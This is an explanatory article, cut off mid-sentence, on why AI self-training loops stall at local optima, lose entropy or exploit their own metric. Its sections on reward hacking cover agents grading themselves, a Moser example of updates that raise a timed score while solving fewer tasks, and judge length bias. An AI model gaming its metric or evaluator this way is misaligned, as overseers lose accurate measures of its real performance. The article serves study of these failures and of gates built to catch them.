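# Local optima in iterated self-training: how self-improvement loops stall and come to exploit their own metric

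## The self-training loop, its metric and its goal

A self-training loop uses an AI system's own outputs to build its next version. The system produces outputs such as answers to maths problems, training examples or edits to its own code. A scoring procedure marks them, and those that score well shape the next version, which repeats the process. The idea predates any machine that could carry it out. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, traces it to I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

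Such loops fail in two ways that people often confuse. A loop stalls when the system stops improving while the loop keeps running, often at a local optimum, a state from which no single permitted change raises the score. A loop can also exploit its metric by raising the score without advancing its designers' goal, which researchers mostly call reward hacking. Telling the two apart requires distinguishing the parts of the loop and identifying which number is rising.

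### One round, step by step

A loop has four parts. The proposer produces candidates. The evaluator scores them, and it may be an answer key, a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to predict a score), a second language model acting as judge, or a vote among answers. The gate is the rule for choosing which candidates to keep based on their scores. The update uses the kept candidates to produce the next version.

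Take a grade-school problem. A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls; how many are left? The answer is 26. Suppose the model writes four solutions. Two of them multiply, subtract and arrive at 26. A third adds the 70 and arrives at 166. The fourth works out 12 × 8 as 86, misreads the 70 as 60, and so arrives at 26 as well. The evaluator is an answer key, so it gives a 1 to the three solutions that end in 26 and a 0 to the other. The gate keeps the ones. The update trains the model on those three texts, which makes similar texts more likely in future, and the new model then faces the problem set again. In symbols:

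next model = update(current model, outputs the gate kept)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Kₜ)

where Kₜ is the set of outputs from Mₜ that passed the gate in round t.

Implementations differ in which model they train each round. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes "resetting" methods, which train the original model on the newest kept outputs, from "accumulating" methods, which train the latest model further. Under resetting, the current model affects the next one only through the outputs it contributes.

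The candidate can also be an entire new version of the system. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) define a round of this kind so that the candidate becomes the next version if the gate accepts it, and otherwise the incumbent stays. A gate on whole versions can therefore reject a bad one. The gate in the baker example inspects only single answers, so nothing in that loop rejects a new model that is worse than the old one.

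### The vocabulary

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

A reward is the number the evaluator attaches to an output. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the average reward of its outputs. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the baker loop is already a rough form of reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing to the reinforcement-learning gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights), so dropping them at the gate has the same effect as giving them a reward of 0.

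Preference training uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt instead of scores, and shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly.

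Three measurements recur. KL divergence measures how far one policy has moved from another. It is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the first and second policies assign to outputs sampled from the first. It is zero when the policies agree everywhere, and trainers often penalise it to keep a model near its starting point. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. A model that divides its probability evenly among four answers has an entropy of two bits, and one that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With independent samples and a success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that solves a problem one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of about 89%.

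### Loops that change weights and loops that change everything else

A loop can leave the model's weights unchanged and instead edit any part of what Chen and colleagues call the harness, which consists of prompts, tool definitions, memory, stored skills (written procedures, usually paired with code), and the program that ties them together. In the loops Gao and colleagues run, the proposer may alter 20 operators that govern reasoning, routing, memory and workflow, while the language model stays fixed. People can read such edits, but they can't read a change to billions of weights. However, Chen and colleagues note that a corrupted skill in a shared library can spread to other agents, whereas developers can roll back a bad weight update.

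Some methods that look like self-improvement fall outside the definition. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen et al., 2026) requires a lasting change to the system's state. Asking a model for 64 answers and taking the majority gives a better answer but leaves the system unchanged. Training the model on that majority answer turns the process into a self-training loop.

### From STaR to the loops of 2026

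Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022. Their inspiration was Expert Iteration, a 2017 method in which a fast learner imitates a slower expert and then replaces it. STaR is the baker loop with one solution per problem, while several later variants draw more. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 3.1% when prompted with worked examples, 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone, and 10.1% with STaR.

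A problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training data, so improvement ends when the model stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues added a step they called rationalisation, in which they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, collected the reasoning it then wrote, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. This raised the score on commonsense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on GSM8K only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

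STaR needs an answer key, but *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the model grade itself instead. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each out of five. The best and worst responses formed a preference pair, and training on these pairs with DPO produced the next model. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a public leaderboard rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%, and then to 22.97% in a fourth iteration. The last gain was half the size of the one before, and the researchers expected saturation.

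The field had grown greatly by 2026. Three quarters of the papers in Chen and colleagues' survey date from that year, though the sample leans towards recent work and includes commercial laboratories' loops only where the laboratories have published them. The STaR recipe is still in use, and *EpiCaR* (2026) takes it as the main iterative baseline. Other loops use self-play, in which one copy of a model poses problems and another solves them, in some systems without any human-written tasks. Self-distillation, which Chen and colleagues date to 2026, uses the same model as teacher and student, but gives the teacher a reference solution. Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code and test the results on coding benchmarks. Evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve generate variants of programs and use an automatic score to select among them. A few loops also revise the evaluator.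 In nearly all of these systems, the scoring is automatic and people audit the outcome.

### Why the goal and the metric are two quantities

The goal is what the designers want improved, such as the share of all problems of some kind that the system solves correctly. Nobody can compute it directly, since most of those problems lie in the future. The metric is the score the loop optimises. For agents that edit both their own policy and the tests it must pass, *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes the agent's self-score (the metric), its true performance in deployment (the goal), and a sealed audit score that the agent has no part in producing. The audit score is a held-out check, which estimates the goal from data that the loop never touches.

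A higher score alone doesn't show whether the model has improved or the metric has made an error. The fourth solution to the baker's problem, for example, earned full marks. When Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly instead of giving hints, right answers with wrong reasoning became more common, the resulting models were worse, and in arithmetic the written working gradually became meaningless. A metric can also be accurate but incomplete. An answer key measures correctness but not calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and *EpiCaR* reports that filtering for correct answers often harms calibration.

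The metric can diverge from the goal even when both are nominally the same measure. Gao and colleagues ran loops on three benchmarks with two models, scoring candidates on a pool of 200 validation examples and reserving 300 others for testing. With a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher on the validation sample, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates were not improvements. Some of these errors came from chance, and more came from reusing the same examples over 30 rounds. Even so, the greedy loops finished between 8 and 36 percentage points above where they started.

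Held-out checks also have weaknesses. On 300 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, which is enough to hide a slow rise or decline. A check also stops being held out once people use it to choose between versions. It can also share the metric's flaws. Yuan and colleagues trained on one language model's judgments and tested with another's, but language-model judges tend to favor longer responses, and the average response grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552 during training. They flagged this problem. Their blind human comparison agreed with the automatic one, but it covered 50 prompts and the researchers were the judges.

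### Four outcomes

With both quantities in hand, the course of a loop falls into one of four patterns.

| Outcome | Metric | Goal, by a held-out check |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement compounds | keeps rising | keeps rising |
| Stall | flat | flat |
| Metric exploitation | rises | flat or falling |
| Collapse without exploitation | falls | falls |

The labels apply to stretches of a run, and one run can pass through several.

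STaR's arithmetic experiments are a clear example of compounding. GPT-J started below 1% on two-digit addition. Without hints, it learned in stages, doing badly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter, so each round's successes made the next round's possible. After 16 rounds of the full method, it reached 89.5%. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on sums of those lengths. Wrong working in addition almost always gives a wrong answer, which helped keep the metric close to the goal. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports a rise in held-out accuracy from 20% to 70% under a gate that the improver could not edit. That gain came from adopting a single strategy, so it is evidence of joint improvement but little evidence of compounding.

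The self-training loop in *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks, stalled. Over 32 rounds of proposed edits to the system's harness, the loop accepted two new principles, in rounds 3 and 4, and no edits to the principles after that, although the researchers designed many of the later proposals themselves. Such a stall does not show that nothing better was within reach. One of the gates that Gao and colleagues tested requires enough statistical evidence to limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. It accepted no edits in any of the six settings and so gained nothing, while the greedy gate gained 8 to 36 points in the same settings.

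*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of exploitation, a chain of updates to a program that has ten tasks and a time limit. Version 0 solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Version 1 solves the first task instantly, is still too slow on the next eight and fails the last, so its measured score is 1 and its true score is 9. By version 5, the program solves five tasks instantly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. Every update passes a gate based on an error-free reading of the measured score, yet makes the program worse. The example is a proof, not an observed run, but it requires no adversary or intention to cheat. Re-testing with a longer time limit would immediately expose the loss.

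Collapse can happen even with a sound metric. Chen and colleagues describe work by Lin on reinforcement learning for code, where the reward was a genuine pass or fail. Pass@1 rose and then fell within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and penalties meant to keep the model near its earlier state did not prevent the fall. Anyone watching the training score would notice this collapse, because the score falls along with the goal. Someone watching the score in the chain that Moser and colleagues built would instead see steady progress for five rounds.

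## Local optima: when no permitted change raises the score

Whether a self-training loop is at a local optimum depends on how the designers score versions of the system, which changes the proposer can make in one step, and which of those changes the gate accepts. One loop can therefore get stuck at a version that another loop could improve.

Write f(x) for the score of a version x, and N(x) for the set of versions that a single permitted change can turn it into. Then x is a local optimum if

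f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in N(x), but f(z) > f(x) for some z outside N(x).

A gate that accepts only higher scores keeps the loop at the local optimum x indefinitely, while a more permissive gate may let it leave. The acceptance rule therefore matters as much as the score and the set of permitted changes.

### A trap made of four bits

Suppose a search runs over the 16 strings of four bits. The string 1111 scores 4. Every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones, so 0000 scores 3, 0001 scores 2, 0011 scores 1 and 0111 scores 0. A hill climber checks the four strings that differ from its current one by one bit, moves to the highest-scoring of them if that raises its score, and otherwise stops.

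From 0111, flipping the remaining zero raises the score from 0 to 4, so the climber goes to 1111. The same happens from the other three strings with three ones. From 0011, adding a one lowers the score by a point and removing a one raises it by a point, so the climber goes to 0001 and then to 0000. It stops there because all four neighbours score 2. The six strings with two ones and the four with a single one all lead to 0000, so 11 of the 16 starts end there, counting 0000 itself.

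Five such blocks joined together make a string of 20 bits, whose score is the sum of the block scores. The climber solves each block separately, so it reaches the best string from (5/16)⁵ of the possible starts, or about 0.3%. It can stop at 32 different strings, 31 of which are local optima. Its average final score is still about 16.6 out of 20, which would look good on a progress chart.

Changing any one part of the set-up removes the dead end at 0000:

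- **The score.** If the score is simply the number of ones, every start leads to 1111. This works because the new score has its maximum at the same string, and a designer who knew where that was would hardly need the search.
- **The permitted changes.** If the climber can flip up to four bits at once, it can go straight from 0000 to 1111. Three flips aren't enough. The price is that on the 20-bit string it must check 6,195 neighbours at each step instead of 20.
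- **The acceptance rule.** Simulated annealing, a standard search method, accepts some losses at random. To leave 0000 by single flips, the climber has to accept three losses in a row before the fourth flip pays off. If the gate accepts one loss in ten, that happens at best once in a thousand attempts.

The rule for choosing among improvements also affects how often the climber falls into the trap. Suppose it tries bit flips at random and accepts the first one that raises the score. From 0111, all four flips raise the score, but only one leads to 1111, which scores 4. The other three lead to strings that score 1. Under this rule, the success rate on five blocks drops from 0.3% to 0.003%.

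Gates in working loops vary in the same way. TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, accepts an edit once there is enough evidence that it is no worse than the incumbent by more than a set tolerance. They added the tolerance to make good edits easier to accept, but it also lets small losses through. Averaged over their settings, TRUST had the highest final gain of the gates they compared, at 24.84 percentage points, and only 2.78% of its accepted updates were not improvements. The greedy gate accepted far more losses by mistake, and its loops finished lower on average. If those losses helped the search out of dead ends, as deliberate losses do in annealing, they did not help enough to match TRUST's average gain.

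When the proposer is a language model, N(x) has no definite boundary, because the model gives some probability to almost any edit. Strictly speaking, the search therefore has hardly any local optima. In practice, it still stalls when the model doesn't produce a better edit within the allowed number of proposals. If the model proposes such an edit once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 30 proposals has about a 0.3% chance of including it. These rare edits become even rarer when the model's outputs lose entropy.

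### Plateaus, saddle points and ceilings

A score can also stop rising on a plateau, where neighbouring versions all score the same. If 1111 scored 1 and every other string scored 0, no score difference would guide the climber towards 1111, though a gate that accepted ties could let it get there by chance. Pass-or-fail scoring creates such plateaus. In a loop such as STaR, an attempt that reaches the wrong answer through a single mistake gets the same 0 as one that is wrong throughout.

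Saddle points occur when versions vary continuously, as a network's weights do. The function f(x, y) = x² − y² has one at (0, 0), where its slope is zero, but a small step along x raises the function and a small step along y lowers it. A saddle point is not a local optimum, because a small change can still raise the score. Training that follows the slope can still become very slow nearby, because the slope there is almost zero.

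At a true ceiling, such as 1111, no possible version scores higher. But the version with the highest score may not be the best one for the intended goal. A coding agent that passes every test in its suite can't raise its score on that suite, even if it still makes many mistakes elsewhere.

These cases all look like the same flat line on a chart of the score. Telling them apart requires changing the search, for example by accepting ties, permitting larger edits or restarting from a different version. If a restart ends with a higher score, the first run had not reached the ceiling. A restart that ends no higher is only weak evidence that it had, because the second run may also have stalled below the ceiling.

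### Fitness landscapes

The picture of peaks comes from biology. In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright drew combinations of genes as positions on a map and their fitness as height, so that a well-adapted species sits on a peak. Dietrich and Skipper note that his picture is reputed to be one of the most famous metaphors in the history of biology. Pigliucci (2008) writes in *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes* that Wright was prompted to draw it by his mentor E. M. East, who feared that biologists wouldn't follow the mathematics.

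Wright worried about the problem shown by the four-bit trap. Selection easily carries a species to the nearest fitness peak, but reaching a higher one may require crossing a valley of less fit forms. He concluded that a species must escape strict control by selection if it is to keep evolving. Similarly, the gate in a self-training loop must sometimes accept a lower score. In the mechanism he proposed, called the shifting balance, a species splits into small local populations. Chance moves some of them off the peak, one may land on the slope of a higher peak, and migration then spreads its genes. More than seventy years later, Pigliucci reported that biologists had still not settled how likely this process is.

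The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman later built the NK model, in which the number of peaks is adjustable. N is the length of a string, and K is the number of other positions that affect what each position contributes to fitness. When K is 0, a climber can improve each position separately, so there is a single peak. When K is N − 1, changing one position alters every contribution, so neighbouring strings have unrelated scores. A string is then a peak if it has the highest score among itself and its N neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). For 20 bits, that gives about 50,000 peaks among roughly a million strings.

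The five-block trap has only 32 peaks on a string of the same length, yet the climber still almost never finds the best one. The difficulty therefore depends on which peaks the slopes lead to, as well as on how many peaks there are.

### Deception

In the trap, most changes that raise the score lead away from the best string. Strings that begin with 1 score 1.125 on average, against 1.5 for those that begin with 0. Strings that begin with 11 average 1.25, against 2 for 00, and strings that begin with 111 average 2, against 2.5 for 000. The same pattern holds for any other choice of positions, so a search that combines the parts with the best averages will build 0000. David Goldberg named this mismatch "deception" in 1987.

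A deceptive score may contain no errors. The best string, 1111, gets the highest score. In metric exploitation, by contrast, something that doesn't serve the goal gets a high score. A loop can therefore stall even when its metric has no errors to fix.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) use a looser definition in *Abandoning Objectives*, where a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. This definition is convenient, but using it to explain why a search failed is nearly circular. Specialists have also disagreed about how much deception matters. Lehman and Stanley cite one researcher who concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging, and others who thought the field had overemphasized it.

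Their maze experiments test directly whether the score itself can be the obstacle. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot, which had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. Some runs selected networks by how close to the goal the robot finished. Others used novelty search, which ignores the goal and selects networks whose robots finish somewhere new. It scores a robot by the average distance from its finishing point to the k nearest finishing points of other robots:

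ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest point, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their time. A third set of runs selected networks at random. All other settings were the same, with 40 runs per method on each maze. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, but in the hard maze a robot had to finish much further from the goal before it could get closer.

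| Networks selected by | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs solved, after 56,334 evaluations on average | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40, after 18,274 evaluations | 39 of 40, after 35,109 evaluations |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal did no better than selecting at random. (A later passage of the paper gives four successes instead of three, which doesn't affect this comparison.) On the medium maze, closeness was a useful but slow guide, so a measure can be more or less deceptive.

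The same paper contains some of the best evidence against relying on novelty. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness in 2 of 100. A robot could now finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about walls. In another test, they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that novelty meant an unusual score. The success rate on the hard maze fell to 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search thus depends on the designer knowing which differences are worth rewarding. Finishing position is a very good choice when the goal is itself a position.

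Later work has weakened the case for abandoning the objective altogether. Quality-diversity methods reward unusual behaviour but also select for performance among candidates that behave alike. Lexicase selection splits the objective into parts and applies them one at a time in random order. It has solved deceptive problems without explicitly rewarding diversity. This suggests that the trouble in the hard maze came from ranking every robot by one measure of progress, rather than from having an objective at all.

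A companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argues that the more ambitious the objective, the less informative its gradient becomes. If so, deception should be common in loops that aim at open-ended self-improvement. *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* describes a similar case on a small scale, in which the aim was to evolve controllers that could learn while navigating a T-shaped maze. At first, fixed rules raised fitness more easily than the ability to learn did, so selection tended to favour the rules. Novelty search significantly outperformed selection for fitness on this task.

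### The Gödel machine and "no local maxima"

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a proof that seems to rule out local optima, and claims that the Gödel machine's self-rewrites are globally optimal, with "no local maxima!"

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

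u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(do not switch now)

and when it finds such a pair, with time left to act on it, the machine carries out the rewrite.

The argument depends on the right-hand side, the utility of not switching. A machine that does not switch goes on searching, so this utility already includes any better rewrite that the search would find later. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for an alternative. The climber in the trap compares a neighbour only with its current string, so it steps from 0011 to 0001 without taking account of where that leads. The Gödel machine can also rewrite almost any part of itself in one step, including the proof searcher, so it is not confined to small changes.

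The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, and a rewrite with a valid proof could then do harm in the real environment. The guarantee is useful in practice only if the axioms are also accurate.

"Globally optimal" also has a narrow sense here. The theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine carries out, and does not guarantee that it will carry out any. The machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful, and Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it never finds a proof. Such a machine would keep running its first program even if better ones existed. It would never make a greedy mistake, but it would still stall, like the loop whose strict statistical gate accepted no edits.

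Some recent papers overstate the scope of the result. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) says it shows that a program able to make provably useful changes "will find a globally optimum solution". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful and limits the claim to changes that the machine makes based on a proof. It also offers a proof that the guarantee extends to its own framework for self-improving programs. If that proof holds, the theorem's conditions apply there too.

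Loops that test their changes instead of proving them do not inherit the guarantee. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice and use coding benchmarks instead. They acknowledge that their system may therefore get stuck in a local optimum, so they keep an archive of earlier agents. A benchmark measures only how well a candidate performs now, so it leaves out the right-hand side of Schmidhuber's inequality, which is what the loop would have found by continuing to search from the incumbent.

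More accurate testing cannot fill that gap. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof of each update with a statistical certificate of improvement, and states that the guarantees are weaker. In the four-bit trap, the step from 0001 to 0000 is a real improvement, so a gate could certify it with no chance of error and the loop would still be stuck. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) discusses as a forerunner, comes closer to measuring the missing quantity because it rates an agent on how productive its line of descendants is instead of on its own score. But it can learn only from descendants that the search has produced.

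### Do large networks have bad local optima at all?

People who train neural networks have good reason to doubt that local optima matter much. Training lowers a loss, so the local optima in question are minima, and large networks seem to have few bad ones. The usual argument is that the loss must curve upwards in every direction at a local minimum, which is unlikely when there are many directions. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, one flat point in 2ⁿ would be a local minimum in a network with n weights. With 20 weights that is about one in a million, and with billions of weights virtually every flat point would be a saddle. Directions in a real network are not independent, so this calculation is only a rough sketch, but it fits the common experience that large networks trained from different starting points reach similar losses.

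Biologists have made the same objection to Wright's picture. Wright himself estimated that an accurate map would need about 9,000 dimensions. Pigliucci describes Conrad's proposal, which Gavrilets later developed more formally, that a population could avoid a valley by an "extra-dimensional" bypass. Two peaks that look separate in the drawing may be joined by a ridge in a dimension it leaves out.

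Extra dimensions help only if some of them lead around the valley. Going from five trap blocks to ten doubles the number of dimensions but lowers the climber's chance of reaching the best string from 0.3% to about 0.0009%.

A more basic problem with applying the result here is that it concerns a fixed loss on fixed data, whereas a self-training loop produces new data each round from its current model. Training can find the best possible fit in every round while the loop as a whole moves toward a point where it can no longer improve.

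Suppose a model has two methods for a type of problem. Method A works 60% of the time. Method B works 90% of the time if it makes up more than half of the training examples, and 30% of the time otherwise. At the start, the model uses B on 20% of attempts. The gate keeps only correct solutions, and training exactly reproduces the mix of methods in the kept data. B's share falls to 11% after one round, then to 6% and 3%, while the overall success rate rises from 54% and levels off near 60%. Every round works as intended and the metric is accurate throughout, but the loop eliminates the method that would have reached 90%. If B had started with more than half of the attempts, the same loop would have ended near 90%.

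The objection is useful as advice on where to look first. When a self-training loop stalls, the data it generates and the gate that filters that data are probably more likely causes than a bad minimum in the weights.

Some loops also change the scoring rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its close relatives keep the evaluation criterion fixed outside the loop, while *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* brings it inside the loop and searches over evaluators as well as agents. A new scoring rule can remove a local optimum, as counting the ones does in the trap, but it can also put the highest peak in the wrong place. We can't tell which will happen from results about the shape of one fixed surface.

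For agents that edit their own code, the argument from dimensions is even weaker, because they have no gradient to follow. They also try few candidates. Zhang and colleagues ran their loop for 80 iterations, with one new agent in each. Some possible edit to the codebase would very likely raise the score, but the loop can't use it unless the proposer writes it.

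## Loss of variety when a model learns from its own outputs

When a loop trains a language model on the model's own answers, each round makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the next round draws its candidates from a narrower range. A better answer that was rare at the start can become too rare to find, even when every reward is correct.

### One training step on three answers

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. It gives the common answer 90% of the time and receives a reward of 0.6, perhaps because the answer is code that passes six of ten tests. It gives the best answer 1% of the time and receives a reward of 1. The other 9% of the time, it gives a useless answer and receives no reward. The mean reward is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.55.

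A language model computes a score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, shift the logits in the direction that raises the mean reward fastest. If every answer has its own logit, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the change as

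Δz(a) = η · π(a) · A(a)

where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of answer a, and A(a) is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the mean. With η set to 1, one exact step does this:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.045 | 0.908 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.45 | +0.0045 | 0.0097 |
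| Useless | 0.09 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.0495 | 0.083 |

The best answer has nine times the advantage of the common one, but its logit rises only a tenth as much because the model gives it so rarely. As a result, its probability falls slightly.

With exact gradients, the model would still eventually favour the best answer. As the useless answer's probability falls towards zero, the mean reward climbs towards 0.6 and the common answer loses its advantage. The best answer's probability falls to a little under 0.5% around step 150, then recovers and passes 50% after roughly 600 steps.

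Nobody can compute exact gradients over all possible texts, so real training estimates them from samples. In a batch of 32 samples, the best answer is missing 72% of the time, rising to 86% when its probability is lowest. A batch without the best answer provides no evidence for reinforcing it. If such a batch contains both other answers, the update favours the common one and lowers the best answer's probability as a side effect. If it contains only the common answer, every reward equals the batch mean and nothing changes.

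The occasional batch that contains the best answer makes up for this on average. But a run has a limited number of batches, and each streak of batches without the answer makes it less likely to appear again. Once its probability has dropped to one in 100,000, only about one batch in 3,100 contains it, and many runs would end before such a batch came up.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a real training run that seems to fit this account. The run used GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage from the mean and spread of the group's rewards. After about 175 steps the model had lost most of its entropy, and its test score levelled off at around the same step. The paper attributes the plateau to the model sampling only a few paths by then and learning nothing new from them.

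The three-answer example leaves out the effect of shared weights. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one problem can make a rare answer to another problem more or less likely.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy collapse is a steep fall in a policy's entropy, often to nearly zero, during training. Cui and colleagues found it in every run without a measure to prevent it. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. By step 800 these shares had reached 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training achieved very little.

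They then fitted a curve to accuracy R on held-back problems and entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. With H in natural units, exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token (a word or piece of a word), meaning the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. The formula therefore implies that accuracy rises linearly as this number falls, reaching a ceiling of b − a when only one choice remains and H is 0.

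The fit predicts accuracy well over short stretches. Using only the first 36 training steps, Cui and colleagues forecast accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three reinforcement-learning algorithms gave the same curve for one model. Cui and colleagues don't claim that the relation is universal, and other teams saw different entropy patterns with different models or when they trained on data from outside the current policy.

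They also derived what makes entropy fall. To a first approximation, for each prompt,

change in H ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls when the answers that gain most are the ones the model already favours. For the three answers above, the formula predicts a loss of 0.028 bits, and the actual loss is 0.027. In the run where Cui and colleagues measured the covariance, it stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling.

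### Does low entropy cause the stall?

Accuracy rises and entropy falls during almost any successful run, so a smooth curve linking them is weak evidence that one limits the other. Experiments that change entropy directly give stronger evidence.

Several papers support Cui and colleagues. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that adding a reward for keeping entropy high improved test results more when the reward was strong than when it was weak. Cui and colleagues found simple rewards of this kind ineffective, so they restrained updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the method, the better of their two variants beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

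But more entropy isn't reliably better. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods at two model sizes and finds that their ranking by accuracy doesn't follow their ranking by entropy. With the larger model, a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on and still finished with 71.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Clip-Cov, the other variant from Cui and colleagues, fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered, because its responses had grown so long that almost all of them hit the length limit before reaching a final answer. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports that Clip-Cov also lost performance late in a long run, and attributes the loss to an explosion of entropy. In the same comparison, GRPO levelled off much earlier, and a method that lowered entropy slowly and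 linearly did best.

Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, since a model that has found the right method should stop trying the wrong ones. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) finds that during the early, rapid gains in performance, entropy falls fastest in incorrect answers. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) therefore considers when the drop happens. A drop after the reward has levelled off is comparatively harmless, but an earlier drop leaves the policy with few options while it still has much to learn.

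Part of the drop may come from the update rule rather than the rewards. Most of these algorithms use clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests clipping with random rewards, from which a model can learn nothing useful. Even then, the clipping limits raise or lower entropy.

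On this evidence, premature narrowing probably causes some stalls. But low entropy alone isn't enough to diagnose such a stall, and a method that keeps entropy high can fail in other ways.

### Sharpening and the limits of self-checking

The runs above used an answer key or a test suite, which gives the loop outside information. Some loops have neither, so the model judges its own answers. Such a loop cannot create information that the model lacks, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can improve the model by drawing on knowledge the model can't easily use. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model can recognise good answers that it rarely writes. Huang and colleagues call the process that makes those answers more common "sharpening".

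In one form of sharpening, the trained policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model, r(y) is the model's own score for answer y, and β sets how closely the new policy stays to the old one. In their theory, Huang and colleagues mostly use the simplest possible score, the log of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. With β = 1, the formula then squares each probability and rescales. In the three-answer example, the common answer would go from 90% to 99%, and the best answer from 1% to about 0.01%.

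Favoring a model's most likely answer helps when that answer is also its best, and does harm otherwise. Huang and colleagues tested this without training by drawing 50 answers from a model and keeping the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step. Training some of the models with one such method also raised performance. In their proofs, success depends on coverage, the probability that the original model already gives to high-scoring answers. In theory, one family of methods can get around that limit by deliberately exploring unlikely answers.

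Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model can gain from its own checking. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f) = J(f after filtering) − J(f)

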